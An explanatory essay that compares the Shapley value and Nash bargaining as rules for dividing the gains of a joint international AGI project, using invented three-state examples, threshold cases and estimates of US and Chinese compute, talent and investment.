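# Shapley value or Nash bargaining: two ways to divide the gains from a joint AGI project

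## What would states be dividing, and between whom?

The Shapley value and the Nash bargaining solution are two rules for dividing what several parties gain by working together. The mathematicians Lloyd Shapley and John Nash proposed them in the early 1950s as part of game theory. The Shapley value gives each member the average of what it adds by joining, taken across every order in which the members could join. Nash bargaining gives each member what it would get on its own and splits the rest equally, unless some members have more bargaining weight than others.

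If several states built artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, they would have to agree on how to divide the gains, probably before anyone knew how large those gains would be.

### The project and its gains

AGI has no settled definition. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which ends in a draft treaty, sets a high bar by defining AGI as a system, or a collection of systems, that can do practically every economically useful task humans can do, more cheaply than human experts. Whether AGI has already arrived is also in dispute. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared in September 2026 that it had, but the AGI Society writes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that it knows of no generally accepted test for AGI. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years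 ago by some older definitions, while by others AI still lacks essential faculties. The wording of the definition would matter a good deal in a treaty. Under Forethought's draft, an expert committee would, if necessary, decide when AGI exists, and the parties would then have at most five years to replace their interim terms with final ones.

A joint AGI project, in Forethought's sense, is one that the governments of several countries sponsor and meaningfully oversee. As of December 2026, none exists. American companies lead the field. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong competitors in China. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka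 (2026) puts one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind.

States have reasons to hesitate before pooling their efforts. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a global project would require a perhaps unprecedented level of coordination, and if it succeeded, it could become powerful relative to any single signatory.

China founded an intergovernmental body for AI in 2026, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 states, including Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. China was still setting up the organization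 then, and planned to focus on practical cooperation and training for countries of the Global South. The organization's stated aims are international cooperation and governance, not building AGI, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry lists "joint contribution and shared benefits" among the organization's principles, but that principle doesn't specify how large anyone's share should be.

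*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, divides the benefits into the resources used to build AI (computing power, data, expertise), access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. Forethought's plan combines several kinds. If they stopped training their own frontier models, even countries outside the project would receive some equity, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty.

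That promise belongs under security, which is harder to specify than income. Some security gains help every state that has them, such as better defences against cyberattack or earlier detection of a pandemic. Others are relative, such as a military advantage that one member gains at another's expense. The project's large costs would also have to be subtracted from the total. Forethought expects the biggest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue.

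### Three states and a project worth 100

This example uses three imaginary states. Leader is the front-runner in developing AGI. Rival is behind but has its own AGI program. Supplier has no program but controls something the other two need, such as the machines that make advanced chips. A project that includes all three is worth 100 after costs, in any unit of money.

| States working together | What they could produce | What the same states would get separately |
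|---|---:|---:|
| Leader alone | 30 | 30 |
| Rival alone | 20 | 20 |
| Supplier alone | 0 | 0 |
| Leader and Rival | 70 | 50 |
| Leader and Supplier | 50 | 30 |
| Rival and Supplier | 35 | 20 |
| All three | 100 | 50 |

All the numbers here are invented, only to show how the rules work. Nobody has measured what a joint project would be worth, and there seems to be no published work that applies both rules to AGI. The numbers are for a case where the gap is narrow, with Leader's own program worth one and a half times Rival's.

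A coalition, in game theory, is any group that might work together, including a group of one. Its *coalition value* is the total gain that the group could produce, written v(group), so that v(Leader, Rival) is 70. A *solo payoff* is the coalition value of a single state: what it would get from its own program if it joined nobody. Supplier's solo payoff is 0, because chip-making machines without an AGI program produce no AGI. (Supplier would still have its ordinary income from selling them. The table counts only gains from AGI.)

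The three solo payoffs add up to 50, and the full project is worth 100. The difference, 50, is the *surplus*. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a paper on how groups of players reach binding agreements, similarly defines it as what the signatories jointly gain by signing.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which considers an AI project led by the United States with its allies, gives some reasons why a joint project could produce a surplus. Partners share the cost, and lenders may charge less when several states each risk a smaller sum than when one state risks an enormous one. Partners also bring resources that the front-runner lacks or could use more of. Britain and Canada, for instance, have AI researchers and a long record of sharing intelligence with Washington. The paper weighs these advantages against the burdens of deciding jointly and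 sharing the benefits, and the added risk to security. If those burdens were heavy enough, three states would produce less together than apart and there would be no surplus to divide, but the table assumes that they are not that heavy.

It also assumes that a group can count on its coalition value whatever the outsiders do. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) explains that game theorists often make this simplification, but it can fail. *Does the grand coalition form?* contains an example in which two players join forces and the third responds by cutting its own contribution from 1/4 to 1/6. The pair ends up slightly worse off, with their combined payoff falling from 7/8 to 31/36. The total for all three rises, and the outsider gains more than the whole increase. In the AGI case, the table's figure of 50 for Leader and Supplier together would be too high if Rival responded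 by racing them or stealing their models.

How the gains are divided may also change their total. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals who each choose when to deploy AGI. If the first to deploy takes nearly all the gains, fear of coming second pushes each rival to deploy early. If they will share the gains equally whoever deploys first, that fear disappears, and each can keep testing until the risk of a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its builders did not intend, is low enough to justify deployment. Real states may be less reassured, since they would have to trust the winner to share the gains. But a credible promise to share could make the AGI safer and so more valuable, an effect that a table of fixed numbers leaves out.

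### Which divisions would hold together

If the three states took a third each, Leader and Rival would have 66.7 between them. They could make 70 as a pair, so they would do better to leave Supplier out. Game theorists say that such a division lies outside the *core*, the set of divisions that no group of members could improve on by leaving together.

The table shows that a split of 50 for Leader, 35 for Rival and 15 for Supplier is in the core. A split of 65, 35 and 0 is also in the core, even though Supplier would get nothing for raising the total from 70 to 100. At the other end, a split of 30, 50 and 20 gives Leader only what it could have made alone, and it is in the core too. Serrano remarks that the core "has nothing to do with fairness", and these divisions illustrate his point. The core rules out divisions that some group would reject because it could make more on its own. In this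 example, it still allows Leader anything from 30 to 65, so the states could disagree widely about the split.

The Shapley value and Nash bargaining each pick a single division, but they use different information. Nash bargaining, in the form used here, needs only the solo payoffs and the value of the full project. The Shapley value also uses what each pair could achieve. Serrano reserves the term "pure bargaining problem" for cases where pairs and other small groups can achieve nothing extra, such as a budget negotiation in which every country has a veto. The three states are not in that position, because any two of them could strike a deal that leaves out the third. Whether such deals should affect the shares is a large part of the difference between the two rules.

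### Prediction and fairness

One can judge a rule for dividing gains by whether it predicts what states will agree on or by whether the division it recommends is fair, and a rule may pass one test and fail the other. For example, a front-runner might well get 65 out of 100 because its partners have no better alternative. A theory could predict this split correctly without giving anyone a reason to approve of it.

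Both uses have been part of the theory from early on. Nash derived his solution for two parties in two ways. In one, he wrote down the steps of a negotiation and worked out where self-interested players would end up. In the other, he listed properties, or axioms, that a reasonable solution should have and showed that only one solution has them all. He thought each derivation helped to justify the other. Serrano, surveying the fifty years of work that followed, is more reserved about the first kind because its results depend on the particular bargaining procedure. He thinks the axioms have the better claim to be called a foundation. He attributes the fairness in both the Shapley value and Nash's solution to an axiom of symmetry, which requires the rule to treat parties in identical positions identically.

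Symmetry is a fairly limited kind of fairness. It does not depend on how the parties reached their positions or whether a state that is ahead deserves to be, and it does not help anyone outside the group. When China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that "every nation needs a seat at the table" because AI will shape the future of all humanity (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Neither rule can reflect that argument, because both start from a list of members and divide the whole total among them. Who belongs on the list is a separate decision, and for most countries it would matter more than the choice of rule.

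Enforcement is a further difficulty for prediction. Nash wrote that his theory needs "a sort of umpire" to hold players to their bargains and to their threats. Firms have courts for this, but states that had built AGI together would have to rely on something else. A member that expected its partners to break the agreement later would place less value on any share they offered now.

### What does not divide like money

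The table gives Leader and Rival a joint value of 70, which implies that they could split the 70 in any way they chose, such as 35 each or 60 and 10. This assumes that the gains are *transferable*, meaning that each unit one state gives up is a unit another state gains, as with money. That assumption is doubtful for AGI.

Income fits it well, and equity that pays dividends fits nearly as well. Access to models fits less well. A state can let a partner use its systems without losing the use of them, so the partner may gain far more than the owner gives up. But the owner may give up far more than the partner gains if it fears that the partner will leak the model or turn it to military use. Money also may not replace some benefits. Clare and colleagues note that a share of the proceeds offers recipients the most flexibility, but may do little for a country that wants its own AI capabilities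 and a say in how the technology develops.

Game theory does not require the assumption. In the general version that Serrano sets out, each coalition has a set of possible outcomes instead of a single total, and each outcome lists what every member would receive. The calculations become harder, and the data become even harder to get, because analysts would need to know how much each government values security relative to income.

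Control is probably the worst fit. Forethought's plan would give the United States 52% of the equity and of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, even if the other voters, with up to 48% between them, all objected. If the American share were three points smaller, the dividends would hardly change, but the United States would need an ally to win any vote. The most important decisions, such as whether to release a model, would instead require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the smaller states could block them if enough of them acted together.

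## How does the Shapley value turn compute, talent and capital into shares?

A state's *marginal contribution* to a group is how much the group's coalition value rises when the state joins. It depends on which states have already joined. In the example, Supplier adds nothing if it comes first, 20 if it joins Leader, and 30 if it joins Leader and Rival.

The simplest scheme, giving each state what it adds by joining last, would require more than the project is worth. Leader adds 65 to the other two, Rival 50 and Supplier 30, for a total of 145, but the project is worth only 100. *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, takes the extreme case of a project that is worth 1 if everyone takes part and nothing if anyone leaves. Each member then adds the whole value, so they can't all receive what they add.

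### Averaging over the orders of joining

Shapley's solution, published in 1953, was to average. In a later paper, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Three states can join in six different orders:

| Order of joining | Leader adds | Rival adds | Supplier adds |
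|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leader, Rival, Supplier | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Leader, Supplier, Rival | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Rival, Leader, Supplier | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Rival, Supplier, Leader | 65 | 20 | 15 |
| Supplier, Leader, Rival | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Supplier, Rival, Leader | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley share)** | **48.3** | **35.8** | **15.8** |

Every row adds up to 100, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. The orders are a way of counting what each state adds to every group it could be part of, not a prediction that the states would join one at a time.

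Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, gives the formula for any number of members. With n members, the share of member i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every group C that leaves i out, including the empty group, and |C| is the number of members in C. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of C come before i in a random order. The second bracket is the value i adds by joining them. With three states, the probabilities are 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each single state and 1/3 for the other two together. Leader's share is therefore 30/3 + (70 − 20)/6 + (50 − 0)/6 + (100 − 35)/3, which is about 48.3.

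This division is in the core. Leader and Rival get 84.2 between them but could make only 70 as a pair, and the other two pairs also get more than they could make on their own. Each state here adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one within it. Game theorists call such games convex, and Narahari proves that the Shapley value of a convex game always lies in the core. If contributions shrink as the group grows, the Shapley value may fall outside the core.

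### The axioms behind the formula

Averaging over orders may look like an arbitrary choice. Shapley defended it by showing that no other rule satisfies a short list of conditions. Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, set out four:

- Efficiency: the members divide the full value of the project, with nothing left over.
- Symmetry: two members who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
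- Null player: a member that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two projects with the same members become one, each member's share of the combined project is the sum of its shares of the two. (Lu and Stancsics use a slightly more general version, linearity.)

Shapley's original list had only three, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry records, because he folded the null player condition into efficiency.

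Additivity is the least obvious of the four. Narahari illustrates it with a cricket match in which the toss matters. A player's expected payoff before the toss should equal the probability-weighted average of the payoffs after winning and after losing it. States planning an AGI project face much larger uncertainties than a toss. Under additivity, each state's expected share is the same whether they apply the rule now, using their average expectations, or later, once they know the outcome.

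Additivity also makes the formula unique. Narahari's proof breaks any table of coalition values into simple pieces, each worth a fixed amount if a particular group is present and nothing otherwise. Within a piece, the group's members are interchangeable, so symmetry requires equal shares, and everyone else is a null player who gets nothing. By additivity, each player's total share is the sum of their shares in the pieces.

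In the example, Leader's solo payoff is 30 and Rival's is 20. Together they could make 70, which is 20 more than they would make separately. This extra is their *pair surplus*, written w(Leader, Rival). The pair surplus of Leader and Supplier is also 20, and that of Rival and Supplier is 15. The three pair surpluses add up to 55, but the full project has a surplus of only 50, so the remaining piece, which belongs to all three states, is −5. Leader gets its solo payoff, half of each pair surplus it belongs to and a third of the remaining piece: 30 + 10 + 10 − 1.7, or 48.3 again. Supplier could produce nothing alone, so its whole share comes from what it adds to others: 10 + 7.5 − 1.7, or 15.8.

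Readers who doubt additivity can derive the same formula without it. If a state's contribution to every group rises or stays the same, it seems reasonable that its share should not fall. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that always meets this condition, so no state would lose by bringing better chips or more researchers.

### Constant returns to scale

Compute (the computing power of advanced chips), talent and capital affect the shares only through coalition values, so we have to assume how much a given stock of them could produce. The next three examples make different assumptions, and all their figures are invented. Supplier now has a little of each input instead of one special input.

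In Example 1, output is 100 × compute^0.5 × talent^0.3 × capital^0.2. Each input is measured as a fraction of the three states' total, so the full project is again worth 100. The exponents add up to 1, so a group with twice as much of every input produces twice as much (constant returns to scale).

| | Compute | Talent | Capital | Output alone | Shapley share | Pay by marginal product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
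| Leader | 70% | 50% | 60% | 61.4 | 62.3 | 62 |
| Rival | 20% | 30% | 20% | 22.6 | 23.0 | 23 |
| Supplier | 10% | 20% | 20% | 14.1 | 14.8 | 15 |

In the last column, each unit of an input receives its marginal product, the extra output from having a little more of that input. With these exponents, half of the output goes to compute, 30% to talent and 20% to capital. Leader owns 70% of the compute, half of the talent and 60% of the capital, so it gets 35 + 15 + 12 = 62.

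A result in Shapley's 1967 paper explains why the two columns are so close. If thousands of small owners hold the inputs and arrive in random order, those who have arrived at any moment hold roughly the same mix of inputs as the whole project, in smaller amounts. Under constant returns, one more chip adds as much to a small project with that mix as to a large one. The chip's average contribution over all orders is therefore its marginal product. The approximation still works well here, even though the owners are three large states.

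Constant returns also leave the states little reason to join. Working alone, they produce a total of 98.1, so the surplus is less than 2, and all of it comes from combining slightly different mixes of inputs. If returns increase with scale, so that doubling every input quadruples output, the Shapley shares are still about 62, 23 and 15. But the states would produce only 38, 5 and 2 alone, and the surplus would be 55. Giving every input its full marginal product would then be impossible, because the total would be twice the output.

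Dividing the output in proportion to a single input does worse. By talent alone, Leader would get 50, less than the 61.4 it could make by itself. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) shows the same problem with three hypothetical towns that could share a waterworks for $10.6 million. If they divided the bill by population, the largest town would pay about $7.07 million, though it could supply itself for $6.5 million. If they divided it by water use, that town would pay even more, $7.42 million. Under the Shapley formula, it would pay about $6.03 million.

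Marginal-product pay and the Shapley value can also differ widely, especially when one party owns all of something. Shapley's example was a landlord and landless peasants. In an AGI version, Leader might own all the data centres, while Rival and Supplier each have an equally good research team. Suppose the data centres produce nothing without researchers, 90 with one team and 100 with both. The second team adds only 10, so marginal-product pay would give each team 10 and leave Leader with 80. The Shapley value gives each team 18.3 and Leader 63.3, because it averages a team's contribution over every order of joining, including the one in which the team joins Leader before the other team does and adds 90.

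If one team could produce only 50, Leader would instead get more under the Shapley value than if each team were paid its marginal product. Each team's marginal product would be 50, so wages would leave Leader with nothing, while the Shapley value would give Leader 50.

### A threshold

Example 2 assumes that AGI needs 75% of the three states' combined compute and that any smaller project produces nothing. Leader has 70%, Rival 20% and Supplier 10%. Leader can't build AGI alone but can with either of the others. Rival and Supplier can't build it without Leader.

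In each order of joining, one state takes the group over the threshold, and the whole value counts as that state's contribution. Leader takes the group over the threshold when it joins second or third, which happens in four of the six orders. When Leader joins first, the second state to join does. Averaging over the six orders gives Leader 66.7 and each of the others 16.7. Division in proportion to compute would give Leader 70, Rival 20 and Supplier 10, while Nash bargaining would give each state a third, because none of them could produce anything alone. Supplier has half as much compute as Rival but gets the same Shapley share, because either state's compute is enough to take Leader over the threshold.

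The position of the threshold matters more than the exact holdings:

| Compute needed | Leader | Rival | Supplier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 65% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 85% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 95% | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

At 85%, Leader needs Rival in particular, and Supplier's chips make no difference to any group. At 95%, everyone has a veto. Each participant has the same amount of compute in every row. States that disagreed about how much compute AGI required would also disagree about their shares, and each would have a motive to favour the estimate that gave it a larger share.

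With the threshold at 75%, the Shapley division is outside the core. The only division in the core gives Leader everything, because Leader could otherwise make Rival and Supplier undercut each other until they accepted nothing. The same thing happens in a market that Shapley analysed in 1967, where some traders own left gloves, others own right gloves, and only pairs are worth money. If one trader has a left glove and two have right gloves, the Shapley value gives the left-glove owner two-thirds of the total, the same share as Leader, while perfect competition would leave the right-glove owners with nothing.

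Shapley defended giving something to traders on the crowded side of a market because they can collude, for instance by holding back some of their gloves to raise the price, and the Shapley value reflects that power. Rival and Supplier could likewise agree that neither would join unless Leader paid both. Whether they should get 33 between them or nothing depends on whether one expects such a pact to hold. If they distrust each other, Leader's threat to go with the cheaper partner is strong.

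### Who counts as a player

The examples so far treat states as the players. Example 3 keeps the output function and holdings of Example 1 but makes the inputs the players. The project produces nothing if compute, talent or capital is missing, so each input gets 33.3. The owners of each input split its share in proportion to their holdings. Leader owns 70% of the compute, 50% of the talent and 60% of the capital, so it receives 60. Rival receives 23.3 and Supplier 16.7.

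The technology is the same as in Example 1, but Leader has lost about 2 points and Supplier has gained almost as many. When states are the players, every group has some of each input, and a group with more compute produces more. Compute therefore earns about half the output, in line with its exponent. When inputs are the players, any group short of all three lacks an entire input and produces nothing, so the exponents don't affect the shares and each input gets a third. Leader loses because its advantage is greatest in compute, whose share has fallen from about half to a third. If compute's exponent were 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, Leader would get about 69 with states as the players and still 60 with inputs as the players.

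Both answers are defensible. When the question is who might leave the project, the players should be the parties that can decide to withdraw, rather than inputs such as chips. Those parties may not be governments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Suppose that two companies in Leader's country each owned half its compute and negotiated separately. The players in Example 2 would then hold 35, 35, 20 and 10. To reach 75%, a group would need both companies and either Rival or Supplier. The formula gives 41.7 to each company and 8.3 to each of the other two. Leader's country would receive 83.3 instead of 66.7 with no extra compute, because two of its members could now veto the project. Such splitting can matter a great deal when there are a few large players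 and a threshold, although Shapley showed that it hardly matters when every player is small and production is smooth, as in Example 1. States would have to agree on who counts as a player before they applied the rule, and they might argue about that as hard as they would about the shares.

### How much the United States and China hold

Compute has the best data of the three inputs. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reported that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. It also reported that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but that they are less powerful on average.

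An earlier dataset, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers 500 large systems, with the United States at about 75% of total performance and China at 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on such systems, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little is public about China's computing infrastructure.

A country's share of computing power can depend on whether chips are counted by location or by owner, because a company based in one country may build its data centres in another, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* documentation points out. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the leading AI chips' computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a unit of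 measurement) into China by then, roughly a third of China's total compute. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

A treaty would have to specify whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counted as a contribution from the United States or from the host country. The company could refuse to let the project use it, but the host country could cut off its power.

Neither measure shows who uses the chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, notes that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on, and finds that the top labs leave much of the world's AI compute unused. National totals therefore include many chips that don't currently contribute to AGI, though a government might redirect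 some of them in an emergency.

A threshold can turn small differences in measurement into large differences in shares. Suppose that AGI required 80% of the world's compute (an invented figure), that the United States had 72% and China 10%, and that everyone else negotiated as one party with 18%. The United States could reach the threshold with either partner, and China's share of the gains would be 16.7%. If China had only 5% and the rest of the world 23%, the United States and China would fall short of the threshold together, and China's share would be zero.

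Compute figures also leave out the states most like Supplier in the original example. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip they use. Taiwan's share of installed compute is therefore a poor measure of what a project would lose without Taiwan. The Shapley value can reflect that loss because it depends on what each group could produce with and without Taiwan. The loss might be small over a year or two, since installed chips would keep working, but over ten years it might be most of the project's value unless others had built their own factories by then.

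There seems to be no recent estimate of national shares of talent as careful as those for compute. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, reports a count by The Economist, based on papers at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, that puts China and the United States well ahead of other countries. The count assigns researchers to the country where they work, so a Chinese citizen at a Californian company counts as American talent. That is right for current output but less so for coalition values, which depend on what would happen if the United States and China stayed apart. Some migrants might go home, and others might lose their security clearance or visa. A count by nationality would err in the other direction by crediting China with many people who do not intend to return. Counting heads also treats researchers as interchangeable, although a handful may contribute more to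 a project than the next thousand.

Investment looks the most lopsided. According to *US vs China*, an anonymous dashboard that draws on Stanford's figures, private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. If the two countries split a project's equity in that proportion, China would get about 4%. But these figures leave out government spending, which is a serious gap for China. They also count investment by where the money went, so a Gulf fund that buys shares in an American lab adds to the American total.

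Money is also a poor guide to what China could build by itself. Its best open-weight models are only about three months behind the leading ones, despite a 23-to-1 gap in private investment. If China could keep that capability after a break with the United States, its solo payoff could be far above 4%. If the capability depends on learning from American models or on smuggled chips, the payoff might be lower than the three-month gap suggests.

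Another difficulty is that governments own little of this compute. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. These projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of them. Before a government could contribute chips to a joint project, it would have to buy them, rent them or compel their owners to hand them over. Treating those chips as free would overstate the coalition's value.

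### Coalition values that nobody observes

Even perfect data on inputs would not give the coalition values. Three states have seven possible coalitions, ten have 1,023, and the 38 founding members of China's new AI organization have almost 275 billion. At most a few of these will ever operate. If the full project goes ahead, nobody will see what Leader and Supplier would have done without Rival, and the solo programs may disappear as well. Critics could therefore object that the Shapley value bases states' shares on guesses about coalitions that never existed.

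This is less of a problem in some other fields. Young and colleagues compared methods of sharing costs, including the Shapley value, on a real regional water system in Sweden. Engineers can estimate the cost of a pipeline for any combination of towns without building it, because they have built many pipelines. Nobody has yet built AGI jointly, so there are no past projects to base estimates on.

AI performance has risen predictably as developers have used more compute and data, in patterns known as scaling laws. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes the continuation of this trend a key assumption of its plan for a joint project. If the trend does continue, analysts could use each group's total compute and data to estimate how good a model the group could train. The same curve would apply to all the billions of groups, so analysts would not need a separate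 experiment for each one.

Research on collaborative machine learning, in which several parties pool their data to train a model, already defines coalition values this way. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) sets the value of a group equal to the quality of the model its combined data would produce. Because models can be copied, the largest contributor receives the full model and the others receive weaker versions, scaled to their contributions, so the rewards can add up to more than the value of the full model.

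Filter and colleagues disagree with earlier work about how to measure a contribution. The usual Shapley value uses differences, so an improvement from 10 to 20 counts the same as one from 80 to 90. Filter and colleagues use ratios, so the first improvement is a doubling and the second a gain of an eighth. If the numbers in the three-state table stood for model quality instead of money, and rewards were strictly proportional to contributions, Leader would receive a model of quality 100 under either method. Rival would receive a model of quality 74 using differences or 54 using ratios, and Supplier would receive one of 33 or 37, respectively. Even perfect measurements of every group's model would not show which method was right.

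Scaling laws predict how well a model performs, but states want to divide income and security. A model that performs slightly better might earn slightly more, or it might take most of the market. A smooth curve fitted to past models would also miss a threshold above the range of the data, and the threshold example shows how much that could change the shares. Scaling laws describe compute and data best. They are harder to apply to talent, because what a few hundred researchers would add to a group depends mostly on ideas they have not had yet. Scaling data would probably be useful for roughly ranking what the largest groups could do over the next year or two, but they seem much too weak to settle whether Supplier deserves 10 or 20.

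The other reply is that states could appoint an arbitrator to set the numbers instead of measuring them. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls proposing in 1962 that firms treat Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions for dividing joint costs among their departments. Accountants cannot discover the sales team's true share of the cost of a headquarters building, but they can apply the same convention every year. Game theorists have also extended the Shapley value to cases where analysts know only some coalition values, although whether the extension gives a single answer depends on the kind of game.

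A firm can impose a convention on its departments, but states would have to accept the arbitrator's figures voluntarily, and each could easily work out how a figure affected its share. In the original example, raising the value of the Leader–Rival pair by 6 gives those two states 1 more each and takes 2 from Supplier. If the arbitrator's estimate of each of the three pairs' values could be off by up to 10 in either direction, Supplier's fair share could be anything from 9.2 to 22.5.

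States might prefer a cruder method. The Swedish municipalities could only guess their future demand for water, so they divided costs by population. Young and colleagues suggest that such stand-ins may persuade people because their size is harder to dispute. Dividing the gains from an AGI project by chips delivered or money paid in would have the same appeal, even if it gave some members less than they could make alone.

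## How does Nash bargaining turn solo programs into shares?

Nash bargaining needs far fewer numbers than the Shapley value. For the 38 founding members of China's AI organization, it would use 39 (the 38 solo payoffs and the value of the full project) instead of almost 275 billion. The solo payoffs are hard to estimate, because somebody has to judge what a national AGI program would be worth without a deal.

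### Nash's problem and his axioms

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two parties who can both gain by cooperating but have to agree on the terms. One of his examples was trade between two nations. He assumed that both parties are rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. According to Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, the outcome should then depend only on which deals are possible and on each party's *disagreement payoff*, or threat point, which is what it would get without a deal.

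Nash measured payoffs in utility, a number for how much a party values an outcome, which also reflects the gambles it would take to get it. Manea (2017), in *Cooperative Games*, gives the modern version of his axioms:

- Efficiency: no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
- Symmetry, as for the Shapley value.
- Invariance: the deal does not depend on the units or the zero point of either party's utility.
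- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals that the parties would not have chosen become impossible, the choice stays the same.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions. The parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u is a party's utility from the deal and d is its disagreement payoff.

The proof uses invariance to choose units in which both disagreement payoffs are 0 and the deal with the largest product gives each party 1. No possible deal can then add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could hold a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of 1 each, and the product of their expected gains would be more than the maximum of 1. So every possible deal belongs to a larger, symmetric set that contains all deals adding up to 2 or less. In that set, efficiency and symmetry pick 1 each.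 Removing the extra deals doesn't change the answer, because none of them was picked.

That last step relies on the independence axiom, which is the easiest one to doubt. Suppose that Leader and Rival had 100 to divide and would get nothing without a deal. Nash's rule would give them 50 each. If Leader's parliament then banned any deal that gave Rival more than 50, the split would stay the same. But the ban would halve the most that Rival could get, so Leader's negotiators might expect a larger share. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative rule that divides the gains in proportion to the most each party could get, which here gives Leader 66.7 and Rival 33.3.

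### Solo payoff plus an equal part of the surplus

When gains are transferable, the product rule gives each state its solo payoff plus an equal share of the surplus, because the product of gains with a fixed total is largest when the gains are equal. Leader and Rival alone would have 70 to divide. Their solo payoffs are 30 and 20, which leaves a surplus of 20. The product is 100 if each gains 10, but only 75 if Leader gains 15 and Rival gains 5. The equal split gives Leader 40 and Rival 30.

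The same reasoning works for three states, with a product of three gains:

| | Solo payoff | Part of the surplus | Nash share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leader | 30 | 16.7 | 46.7 |
| Rival | 20 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| Supplier | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Each extra point of a state's solo payoff raises its share by two-thirds of a point and lowers each other state's share by a third of a point. A state therefore has a reason to exaggerate what its program could do alone. It may even have a reason to fund a program it plans to give up once it joins.

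The gains need not be equal when the parties have no money or equivalent to exchange. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter nine household objects. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill is then 12 better off and Jack 5, each in his own units. If both measured their gains in dollars and could also pay each other, each object would go to whoever valued it more. The total gain would be 18, and each would get 9. States that could trade only access to models or promises about security would be closer to the barter case, and an equal split of the surplus might be impossible.

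### Offers, counteroffers and patience

Nash's axioms don't describe how the parties bargain. Ariel Rubinstein modeled that process in 1982, and *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) likens it to bargaining in a bazaar. One party proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes its own proposal a little later. They can keep taking turns for as long as they like, but both lose from delay.

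Suppose Leader and Rival are dividing the surplus of 20, and each round of delay reduces its value by a tenth. Call the proposer's share x. A state that refuses an offer becomes the proposer in the next round and can expect x, which is worth 0.9x now. So it will accept 0.9x and nothing less. Since x and 0.9x must add up to the whole surplus, the proposer gets 52.6% and the other state gets 47.4%. If the loss per round is only 1%, the proposer gets 50.3%. As the delay between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and the split becomes equal.

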